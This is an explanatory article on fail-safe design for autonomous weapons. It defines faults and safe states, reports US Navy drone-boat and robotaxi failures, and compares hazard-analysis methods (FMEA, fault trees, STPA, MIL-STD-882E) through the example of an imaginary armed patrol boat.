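# Fail-safe design for autonomous weapons: what a machine should do when its software or sensors fail

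## What counts as a failure, and what is a safe state?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some shoot down missiles approaching a ship or a base, while others search an area and fly into the targets they find. Fail-safe design is the practice of deciding in advance what a machine will do if, for example, a sensor fails, its software crashes or its radio link drops out. Lifts and factory presses are usually designed to stop. But a weapon may be in the air, armed, or guarding people when something goes wrong, so its designers first have to decide which condition counts as safe.

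That definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces. It covers both weapons that an operator can override and those that run unsupervised. International forums have no agreed definition (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a Pentagon push to put AI into weapons while no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means.

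The American test depends on what the machine does, whatever its physical form. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose extending the definition to software that assigns targets to many drones at once. If that software counted as part of the weapon, its crash on a distant server would be a weapon failure, rather than just a drone's loss of an outside service.

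Failures are easier to analyse by function. An autonomous weapon moves, senses its surroundings, decides what to attack and when, releases force, and reports to the people in charge. Deciding involves several tasks. The Department of Defense directive lists acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking them, timing the shot, and guiding the munition on its final approach. A machine can do all of this and still count as only semi-autonomous, as long as an operator picks the individual target or the specific group of targets.

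A failure in one function often causes harm through another. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), a handbook for people who design and buy military robots, includes the case of a ground vehicle that loses its communications and keeps rolling down a slope into people or other vehicles.

### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard engineering definitions of fault, error and failure. A fault is the cause of the problem, or what investigators judge to be the cause. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong and could lead to a failure. A failure occurs when the service the system delivers departs from correct service.

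An imaginary patrol drone is supposed to fly 100 metres above the ground. It reads the height of the terrain from a stored map, but a programming mistake makes the software drop minus signs. This mistake is the fault. It stays dormant over most land, which is above sea level. When the drone enters a valley 400 metres below sea level, the software reads the height as plus 400. That wrong number in memory is the error, and nobody outside the machine can see it yet. The navigation fails when the software adds 100 and sends the drone to 500 metres above sea level, which is 900 metres above the valley floor.

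The failure can spread, because one component's failure acts as a fault for the next. The drone's target classifier, the program that sorts camera images into targets and everything else, now receives pictures taken from nine times the intended height. It may label a tractor as a rocket launcher, even though its code is sound and the camera works.

Not every error becomes a failure. A radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground directly, would have given the software a second figure to compare with the first. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never show outside the system, because spare capacity absorbs them or because the corrupted value is overwritten before anything uses it. They call an error latent if it is present but undetected. This is the difficult case for a weapon, because a latent error doesn't trigger the fallback (the preset action that a machine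 takes once it detects a failure).

A system can also fail while doing exactly what its designers specified, if the specification left something out. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of automated functions in road vehicles, attributes hazards to insufficient specification or performance as well as to failures (ISO, 2022). The military equivalent would be a classifier that misidentifies a snow-covered ambulance because its developers never trained it on one, even though no part of the weapon is faulty.

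American policy defines failure broadly enough to cover all of this. For the Department of Defense it means an actual or perceived loss or degradation of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended. The word "perceived" seems to bring in cases where the operators wrongly believe that something has broken. The causes that the directive names are:

- human error, and faulty interaction between people and the machine
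- malfunctions
- degraded communications
- software coding errors
- enemy cyber-attacks, and enemy infiltration of the industrial supply chain
- jamming (noise that drowns out a signal), spoofing (a false signal that passes for a real one), decoys, and other enemy countermeasures
- situations on the battlefield that nobody anticipated

The list is open-ended, and about half of it describes an opponent's actions, which designers of lifts and car brakes have to consider far less. Avižienis and colleagues classify an attack as a malicious external fault. It can cause an error only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. So even when an enemy transmitter causes the failure, engineers can usually fix something inside the weapon.

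### Two ways to fail people

A weapon that has failed can hurt people by firing or by not firing.

An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. The Department of Defense also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A missed engagement is a failure to fire at a real threat that the weapon was meant to stop, such as a missile that then hits a ship.

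Official documents cover wrongful firing more fully than failure to fire. The directive's glossary has an entry for unintended engagement but none for failure to engage. The Department of Defense guide gives five example mishaps: abnormal operation or degraded performance, inadvertent firing, firing on unintended targets, damage to the system from its own weapon, and collision. Only the first could cover a defensive gun that fails to fire at an incoming missile.

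Missed engagements do count indirectly. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives, not reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". According to the guide, an unmanned system under hostile fire should likewise put the defence of personnel ahead of its own survival.

The same conflict arises in systems other than weapons. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, an earlier version of the same scheme, observe that availability (readiness to deliver correct service) can conflict with safety (the absence of catastrophic consequences), which forces designers to make trade-offs. In a weapon, the trade-off can be very direct. If designers raise the score that a classifier must reach before a gun fires, the gun will shoot at fewer innocent aircraft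 but let more missiles through.

### What a machine can do when it fails

Engineers have names for the main responses to a failure, and each has a familiar machine behind it.

A railway signal is the classic example of a *fail-safe* device, which moves to a known safe state when something goes wrong. In a common design, a weak current through the rails keeps the signal green. A train on the line, a broken rail or a flat battery cuts off that current, and the signal turns red.

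A *fail-silent* machine produces no output rather than a wrong one. Some critical systems use pairs of computers that do the same calculation and disconnect their own output if their answers differ. Any system that relies on that output must then operate without it.

An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to be *fail-operational*, meaning they keep working after a failure. Several computers share the task, and if one fails, the others continue.

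In *graceful degradation*, a system keeps running with reduced function instead of stopping. A modern car that detects a bad engine sensor may go into limp mode, which reduces power and turns on a warning light but lets the driver continue slowly to a garage. Avižienis and colleagues describe a degraded mode, in which the user still has some of the needed services after a partial failure.

"Fail-safe" is the hardest of these terms to define. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, meaning that the harm from each is about as large as the benefit correct service would have brought. The Department of Defense glossary defines the term as "reverting to a predicted or known safe state". This second definition concerns the state the machine ends up in rather than the amount of harm, so a system that meets it is only as safe as the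 state someone chose.

A weapon will normally need several of these responses at once, because its functions call for different ones. For example, the guide advises that a weapon with a detected fault in target classification should alert the operator and stop selecting and engaging targets autonomously. Its reporting therefore has to keep working, and if the weapon is an aircraft, it also has to keep flying.

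### States and modes

A plan for failure has to specify the condition the machine should move to. The Department of Defense guide distinguishes between a system's state and its mode. A *state* is a condition in which a system or subsystem can exist, and it can be in only one at a time. "Weapons armed" is a state. A *mode* is what the system is doing from the user's point of view, such as transit, training, maintenance, or carrying out a mission. The same state can be harmless in one mode and lethal to the ground crew in another, so engineers have to judge the risk of each state in each mode. Some combinations of modes lead only to safe states, some only to unsafe ones, and some to a mixture.

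Much of the danger arises when a system changes from one state to another. According to the guide, a system should power up with its propulsion off and its weapons disabled, and it should reject any command that is invalid for its current state. The guide also considers whether an order to fire still stands if a drone with live weapons loses its link just after receiving the order and later regains it. It recommends that the drone and its weapons default to the planned or expected state, which requires someone to have planned that state in advance. People approaching such a machine should treat it as unsafe until they have verified that it is in a safe state.

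Software that learns in service makes this bookkeeping harder, since it may create new states, and even new modes, that no analyst has assessed.

### Two definitions of a safe state

The guide gives two inconsistent definitions of "safe state", one in the discussion of states and modes in section 2.2 and the other in the glossary.

| | Section 2.2 | Glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Test | The system poses an acceptable level of risk for its mode and environment | The system "can perform no harm to humans, or other entities" |
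| Does the answer depend on the task? | Yes | No |
| "Weapons armed" during transport and storage | Not safe | Not safe |
| "Weapons armed" while engaging a target | Safe, "except to the enemy" | Not safe |

A weapon can rarely meet the glossary's test while doing its job, because its job is to harm something. The enemy crew are humans, and an incoming missile is presumably one of the "other entities". Holding fire does not solve the problem, because a drone with its weapons locked still has mass, speed and fuel, and can fall on a house. Taken literally, the glossary describes a weapon that is unloaded, switched off and parked. That definition works in a depot, but it is of little use to a designer deciding what a machine should do when it loses a sensor at 3,000 metres.

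The definition in section 2.2 is closer to civil practice. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary for automated driving, follows the car-safety standard ISO 26262 in defining a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Elsewhere in the guide, the advice on broken communication links calls for a "safe (or acceptable risk) state", so at least part of the guide evidently uses the looser meaning.

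The difference matters in practice because the guide also calls for an abort function that takes the system to a safe state, and for a preset safe state after any safety-significant failure. An armed aircraft in flight cannot meet these requirements under the glossary's definition. Designers can meet them under section 2.2, but only after they have specified the mode, the surroundings and the risk, and someone with authority has accepted that risk. The people exposed to the danger may have no part in judging whether it is acceptable.

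The guide illustrates a preset safe state with an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat detected the failure, switched to its preset state as designed, and spun in circles until it ran out of fuel. The same response to the same fault might well be an acceptable risk on an empty test range, but it would be hard to defend in a busy harbour. The Department of Defense suggests a remote shut-off switch as the alternative.

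## Why is stopping not always safe?

The boat with the snapped steering cable reached its preset safe state as designed, so the weakness lay in the designers' choice of state. Switching off the engine looks like the obvious alternative, but stopping can go wrong in several ways too. Designers can check any safe state they have in mind against four conditions:

1. The machine can reach the state using only the parts that still work.
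2. The state stays safe without further control, whether from an operator or from the machine's own software.
3. A machine in that state endangers nobody nearby.
4. An enemy gains little by forcing the machine into it.

The Department of Defense guide gives advice relevant to all four, though it doesn't list them together. It advises planners to consider the machine's remaining fuel or energy when choosing emergency recovery points. It also calls for a way to keep parts from moving while a crew recovers the machine, and warns that the recovery site may hold people and equipment that need protection. Captors could find sensitive information in a machine or use the machine themselves, the guide notes, which gives an enemy a reason to trigger a weapon's fallback deliberately.

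### "Stop" in five machines

The same fallback, stopping on the spot, gives different results in different machines.

| Machine | Can it reach a stop? | Does the stop last? | Are people nearby safe? | Does an enemy gain little? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked gun turret | Yes | Yes, if the lock holds without power | Yes, apart from those it defends | **No** |
| Ground vehicle | Yes, if the brakes work | Yes, if the brakes hold without power | **Not on a busy road** | **Not near the enemy** |
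| Boat | Only the engine stops | **No, it drifts** | Not in a shipping lane | Not if the enemy can tow it away |
| Aircraft | **No, unless it can hover or land** | A hover lasts as long as the battery | Not if it comes down on them | Depends on where it lands |
| Munition in flight | **No** | No | Depends on where it lands | Not if it lands intact |

A gun turret bolted to the ground is the weapon most like the factory press. A simple circuit can cut power to the trigger and lock the barrel without relying on the camera or the radio, and the gun then stays where it is. But while the gun is off, attackers have a gap in the defences, and the people it protects may have no other protection.

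A ground vehicle needs brakes that hold when its other systems fail. Heavy lorries already have them. Springs apply the parking brake and air pressure releases it, so the brake stays on if pressure is lost. A vehicle built this way can stop and stay stopped on most ground, but whether it should depends on where it is. On a narrow road it blocks the convoy behind it, and close to the front it becomes easy for the enemy to hit or capture.

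A boat that cuts its engine at sea keeps moving, because wind and current push the hull. An anchor helps only in shallow enough water, and holding position with the motors requires the navigation and control systems that may have just failed.

The spinning boat looks a little better in this light, because a boat with a running engine and no steering can circle without further control and stay in roughly the same place, apart from drift. But it will be adrift anyway once the fuel runs out, and until then it can hit anything inside the circle. The remote shut-off switch that the guide suggests would set the boat adrift sooner, and would work only if the radio link did. Shutting off the engine is probably the better choice in a harbour with a tug at hand, but it might be worse upwind of a shipping lane with no tug for miles.

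A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down. The closest alternative to stopping is to land or crash in a place chosen beforehand. The Department of Defense guide gives the example of an unmanned aircraft that lost propulsion and tried to glide to a safe waypoint, and it allows "crash in a safe zone" as a preset course of action.

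There are even fewer options for a munition in flight, which will come down within seconds or minutes whatever the software does. Designers can decide whether the warhead still explodes and, if the steering works, where the munition lands. An explosion in the air drops fragments, while an intact warhead leaves an unexploded weapon that somebody has to clear.

### Three Navy tests in 2025

The best military evidence comes from three publicly reported accidents with US Navy drone boats, which happened within about three months. At the time, the Pentagon was trying to buy thousands of air and sea drones through its Replicator programme.

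In May 2025 the Navy was launching 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, control software made by the defence company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. This account comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises the same report, puts the number of boats that idled at "over a dozen", so some of the 30 may have kept working.

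Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, relays the company's statement that several uncrewed vessels needed a tow to shore after a software fault, which engineers fixed before testing resumed. Accounts differ on how dangerous the night was. The Journal saw a routine follow-up report in which four sailors complained of continuous safety violations and wrote that Anduril had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone immediately corrected and vetted the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril called the failures reported in the press a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests and suspected its competitors of supplying the stories.

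A boat that rejects a bad command and then does nothing may be working properly. Under the Department of Defense guide, a machine that rejects an invalid command should report it and revert to a preset action, and one of the guide's examples is "do nothing". If the inputs in May really were invalid, the boats followed much of that advice and still became a hazard. A boat that does nothing at sea drifts, and a dozen drifting boats are much harder to collect than one.

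In the second accident, the drone boats' engines were already in neutral and their autonomy mode was off. Support vessels were towing them out of a harbour in southern California one day in June when one drone, running software from the contractor L3Harris, switched into autonomy mode. The software required it to stay 80 metres away from all other objects, but it was tied to a towboat. It sped off, swerved back and forth in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The drone then turned and came back at speed, for reasons that remain unclear. A second captain steered a towboat into its path while a third crew pulled the first captain out. The episode lasted three minutes. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

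According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent the drone a message that disabled the lock keeping it out of autonomy mode. The boats later got a physical button to block such commands and a prominent display of their current mode. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had proven able to control a mix of uncrewed craft from different manufacturers.

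Reuters covered the same accident in August 2025, citing four unnamed people. It reported that BlackSea Technologies had built the drone vessel and that the captain had declined medical attention. Another unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter blamed both this accident and a July collision on a combination of software failures and human error.

Neutral gear with the autonomy switched off is a sensible safe state for a boat under tow. But in this case, according to Manson, one mistaken message from the shore was enough to remove the lock, and the towing boat's captain had no way to take control. The Department of Defense guide recommends requiring at least two independent, validated messages in the right order for safety-significant commands, which is meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

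The July collision happened during another test off California. A drone boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat ran into its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. One boat came from BlackSea and the other from its rival Saronic. The collision is well established, since Reuters obtained videos, had two sources verify them, and matched the landscape and the markings on one hull to other images. The explanation is less certain because it comes only from the unnamed person who also explained the June accident.

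Two more unnamed people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, then indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on either accident, and the Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

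"Stalled" could mean that the first boat broke down or that it entered a preset fallback. Either way, other vessels have to steer around a motionless boat, and the second boat didn't. A designer who chooses "stop" as the fallback for one member of a swarm is therefore relying on the obstacle sensors of all the others, and that may be unwise in a test of new software.

All three accidents happened before the Navy had put live weapons on such boats. Manson writes that the people behind Replicator were not yet comfortable with live ammunition on an unmanned vessel.

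### Stopping in traffic

Most military tests take place out of public view, but driverless cars stop in public, and the car industry has spent years arguing about what a safe stop is. It calls one a *minimal risk condition*, a term from SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the levels of driving automation. Stanford CIS (2022), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, describes it as basically where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A level 4 car has to achieve this without a human driver.

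In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask for confirmation first. They crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that Saturday, but the requests for confirmation piled up, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some waited in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

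Waiting for confirmation is a cautious rule for one car, but it causes a traffic jam when a single cause makes a whole fleet wait at once. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and suggests that a control system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear such a jam. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and raises the concern that hundreds of cars could freeze after an earthquake or a flood. Waymo's remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they would stop less and cross dark intersections "more decisively".

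A larger stoppage followed in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis run by the technology company Baidu halted in the road, and the police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The suspected failure triggered safety stops, and minor collisions occurred (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, where passengers sat for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). A police officer said that the doors did open, but that the traffic outside was heavy and some passengers hesitated to get out (GDN Online). Videos showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped robotaxis (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

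The police reported no injuries in Wuhan, and the harm from these stoppages seems to have been mostly delay, though delay matters more when an ambulance is behind the car. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes how Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. That same week, the US road-safety regulator said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from the manufacturers, according to *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026).

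### Stop here, or move somewhere better?

A car that shouldn't stop in its lane can pull over first, but to do that safely it has to detect what is around it, and after a failure or a crash it may not be able to. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Staying stopped in the lane, which caused so much trouble in Wuhan, would have been far safer here.

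The four conditions can therefore conflict, because reaching a better stopping place usually requires more of the machine's functions when fewer of them are working. Stanford CIS proposes distinguishing the *attainable* minimal risk condition from the *expected* one. The attainable condition is the best state the car can reach given everything that has gone wrong, including faults in the automated driving system. The expected condition is the state the car should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for faults in the driving system.

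Three of its examples show the difference. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic or a blizzard blocks the road, no driver could get the car to the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. If the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder, stopping in the lane may be the best it can do. But the car and the road would still have allowed a stop on the shoulder, so on this view the driving system has failed, even if nobody is to blame.

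The definition of a minimal risk condition is circular unless it sets a minimum standard. If the condition is whatever the system can manage in its present state, every system always reaches it, and a car that can only stop in its lane earns the same rating as one that reliably reaches the shoulder. Stanford CIS concedes that engineers can't easily say where the driving system ends and the rest of the car begins. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

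SAE's *ADS* (2026), a submission on United Nations rules for automated driving, notes that the text doesn't require a report when a car completes its fallback but stops in an unsafe location, and doesn't define an unsafe location. A fleet's cars could therefore stop regularly in the fast lane without those stops appearing in the records a regulator receives.

Weapon designers face the same circularity in the first of the four conditions. A drone that has lost its navigation can always reach some state, even if it does so by falling to the ground. We can judge whether it has failed only if someone has written down beforehand which state it should reach in that place with that kind of damage. The Department of Defense guide partly addresses this by listing the machine's location and any battle damage among the factors that should determine which safe state applies. Operators should also be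 able to change the recovery points during a mission.

The guide's example of a more ambitious fallback than stopping is a ground vehicle that lost its command signal and drove itself to a preset exit point at reduced speed, with sensors to detect obstacles behind it. Driving away keeps the vehicle from blocking the road or becoming an easy target, but it requires navigation, an engine and the rear sensors, any of which could fail next. The guide therefore calls for redundant preset responses. For this vehicle, the obvious backup is a brake that holds without power, even though it might leave the vehicle in the middle of the road.

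## How do engineers work out what can fail, and test the fallback?

A brake that holds without power will help the retreating ground vehicle only if its designers foresaw that the engine or rear sensors might fail during the retreat. Engineers use three main methods to find such problems in advance. Failure mode and effects analysis examines how each part could fail and how that would affect the whole machine. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and traces its possible causes. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked.

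To compare the methods, suppose a navy wants to protect anchored ships from small boats packed with explosives. It buys an uncrewed patrol boat with a machine gun, a camera, satellite navigation, a collision-avoidance radar, a target classifier and a radio link to an operator on shore. Once the operator activates the gun inside a marked area of water, the boat can select and fire on attackers by itself.

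### From each part upward

In a failure mode and effects analysis, engineers list every part of the boat and every way each part could fail. For each failure, they write down how it affects the neighbouring parts and the boat as a whole, how anyone would notice, and what the boat should do. Then they rank the failures so that the worst get attention first.

The camera might go black, and then the classifier has no picture and finds no targets. It might also freeze on its last image, which is worse because the classifier keeps receiving a normal-looking picture of water that was empty a minute ago.

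The Department of Defense guide says that designers of an uncrewed boat also have to analyze failures that a human operator would have prevented on a crewed one. A sailor might smell an overheating cable, for instance. The guide also warns that a kit that turns an ordinary vehicle into a robot may not detect a failure in the vehicle itself.

The main weakness of this method is that it examines parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, list its assumptions, including that parts operate independently and behave the same way alone as in the whole machine. They accept that these assumptions were roughly true of older electromechanical systems, but argue that they are much less true of systems with software. On the patrol boat, a slightly wrong compass and a slow camera might each be harmless alone but together put a shot into the wrong boat. The analysis would miss this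 combination because it lists each fault separately.

### From the accident downward

To build a fault tree, engineers start with one accident, such as "the gun fires at a fishing boat", and work out what must be true for it to happen. The gun must be unlocked, point at the fishing boat, and receive a command to fire. Since the accident requires all three conditions, the engineers join them with an AND gate. The command could come from a classifier that mislabels the fishing boat as an attacker, a mistake by the operator, or an electrical fault. Any one of these is enough, so the engineers join them with an OR gate. They keep breaking each cause into its own causes until they reach events they can measure or fix.

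The finished tree shows the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the accident. If one of those combinations is a single event, one broken part can kill someone. Engineers can also use the tree to calculate the accident's approximate probability by multiplying probabilities at the AND gates and adding them at the OR gates, although a power supply shared by two branches would make that calculation wrong.

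Designers can use the same logic to decide how many sensors must agree before a machine acts. Lecture slides from MIT (2009) give the example of three altimeters. A low reading from one is enough to trigger an action that makes the system safer, but all three must agree before an action that makes it more dangerous. By that rule, a gun should lock after a single warning and unlock only when every sensor agrees, unless locking it would leave a ship undefended.

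The tree's contents depend on who draws it. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006), in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, complain that the method gives no help in choosing which events to include or in knowing when the analysis is complete. The probabilities can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

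### Unsafe commands when nothing is broken

Some accidents happen without any part breaking. Leveson and Thomas describe a planned test in which a US Navy pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software's designers had programmed it to choose another missile if the selected one was in a poor position. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. An engineer who had listed only the parts that could break would not have found this hazard.

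STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as failures of control. Its four steps, as Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets them out, are roughly these:

1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, and decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back. Operators and their managers belong in it too.
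3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon.
4. Work out how each of those unsafe commands could come about.

On the patrol boat, one of the commands is "lock the gun". It is dangerous not to give this command if the classifier has failed, but also dangerous to give it if an attacker is 200 metres from an anchored ship. The command can also come too late, after the boat has drifted out of its permitted area, or the lock can end too soon, if a computer restart releases it while mechanics are on deck. STPA therefore treats the fallback itself as a possible cause of harm, which the older methods can easily overlook. The towing accident of June 2025 also fits the third step, because the drone boat acted on a message removing its autonomy lock that should not have been sent at that moment.

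The US Missile Defense Agency used a version of STPA to assess the national missile defence system, which joined radars, ships and interceptors from separate programmes. Each programme had done its own safety work, but connecting the parts created new risks. According to Pereira and colleagues, the team filled in a worksheet for every command in the system. They illustrate the method with a fictional interceptor that could be launched inadvertently.

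In their example, a "fire enable" command makes a launch station accept launch orders that it would otherwise reject. If someone sends it by mistake or too early, a second error could then launch a missile. If it arrives out of order with "fire disable", the station could stay ready to launch when nobody intends it to. But if the command never arrives, the worksheet records no contribution to the hazard, only a possible "mission assurance concern". In a real attack, that missing command could let a warhead through. STPA can deal with missed engagements, but only if someone lists "an incoming missile gets through" as a hazard in the first step.

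Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at much lower cost. The claim needs some caution because they are promoting their own method and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for evidence. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, is more guarded about a stricter version of the fourth step, reporting that it frequently catches flaws nobody knew about but that the extra rules take longer to teach.

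STPA also lists what could go wrong without estimating how likely it is, and Pereira and colleagues stress that engineers must check each possibility against the system as built. The analysis misses any command that nobody drew in the diagram.

### Ranking what the analysis finds

The US military ranks hazards using MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). It has four levels of severity, from "catastrophic" to "negligible". A catastrophic hazard could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. A negligible hazard could cause an injury without a lost working day, or a loss below $100,000. Probability runs from "frequent" to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a separate level for hazards that designers have eliminated.

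A grid combines the severity and likelihood scores into a risk rating of high, serious, medium or low. A hazard that could kill someone is rated high if it is "occasional", serious if it is "remote", and still medium if it is "improbable". The top severity level starts at one death, so a fault that could sink a ferry gets the same severity score as one that could kill a single mechanic.

The standard also ranks remedies by effectiveness. Removing the hazard comes first, then changing the design to reduce it, then adding devices that interrupt an accident, then warnings, and finally training and procedures. Most fallbacks are devices that interrupt an accident, so they rank third. A metal stop that prevents the patrol boat's gun from turning towards the anchored ships is better than software meant to do the same.

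The standard grades software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware and how bad the result could be. The grade determines how thoroughly the developers must examine the software, which the standard calls the level of rigour. The grade doesn't rely on the probability that a single software function will fail, which the standard calls "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing on historical data. Engineers can measure how fast a steel bolt wears out by studying thousands of similar bolts, but software doesn't wear out and each program is largely unique.

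| Software control category | What the software does | Minimum work if a mishap could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, with no chance for a person or safety device to step in | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in | The same |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
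| 4. Influential | Gives operators safety information, but they need not act on it to avoid a mishap | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning here than in the directive on autonomous weapons. A gun that an operator can override might belong in category 2 against a slow boat, but in category 1 against a missile that arrives before anyone can react. If the developers skip the required work on category 1 software that could kill someone, the risk is recorded as high. The programme manager can then pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of that risk, so the standard doesn't forbid skipping the work.

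This system works less well for a classifier than for an ordinary program. An engineer can read every line of a neural network's code and learn little about which boats it will mistake for attackers, because that behaviour comes from training on examples. The Department of Defense guide applies the same level of rigour to AI but notes that learned behaviour is hard to verify. It recommends confining that behaviour, where practical, within fixed limits that engineers can check.

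The standard may change. By October 2024, a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in it and was considering whether to revise, replace or cancel it, according to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024). The Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a set of local safety rules dated 1 May 2026, still builds on the existing version. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also finds little in the standard about specific remedies for each level of risk, and suggests borrowing from the car industry.

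### One boat, four failures, four phases

After ranking the hazards, the designers have to choose a fallback for each failure. The table below gives what is probably the imaginary patrol boat's least harmful response in each case. These responses apply if the boat has correctly identified what failed, the gun aims with the camera, and the radar works separately. In the engagement phase, an attacker is racing towards a ship with people on board, and the operator has already approved the attacker as a target.

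| Failure | Harbour | Transit | Search | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Stay moored, gun locked | Lock the gun, slow down and return by radar | Lock the gun and report radar contacts | Cease fire, warn the ship and track the attacker by radar |
| Navigation | Stay moored, gun locked | Slow down and let the operator steer by camera | Lock the gun, since the boat may have left its area | Keep firing at the approved attacker while the operator watches, then lock the gun |
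| Classifier | Stay moored, gun locked | Carry on with the gun locked | Keep patrolling and let the operator pick targets | Hand the gun to the operator |
| Link | Stay moored, gun locked | Drive slowly to a preset point | Lock the gun and go to a preset point | Keep firing at the approved attacker until the approval expires, then lock the gun and leave |

Stopping the engine works in harbour and almost nowhere else. Locking the gun works in many more situations, but it is the wrong response to a lost link or lost navigation during an engagement, because the camera, classifier and gun all still work and locking the gun would leave the ship's crew undefended against the explosives. Carrying on is right if the classifier breaks in transit, but reckless if the camera breaks during an engagement.

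The link row follows the Department of Defense guide, which advises that a weapon with unexpected communication problems should not engage targets that no operator has selected, and that earlier approvals should expire. Other cells are debatable. For example, if fishing boats surrounded the attacker, ceasing fire might be the better choice in every row of the engagement column.

Several failures can also happen at once. The usual response to a broken classifier is to ask the operator, but the machine can't do that if the link has failed too. Jamming can disable satellite navigation and the radio together. Four possible failures make 15 combinations, so a full table for four phases would have 60 cells, and this one fills only 16. The guide calls for responses to multiple failures as well as single ones.

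### Breaking things on purpose

Filling in a cell settles what the boat should do. Engineers then test whether the boat does it by deliberately causing a fault and watching what happens, a method called fault injection.

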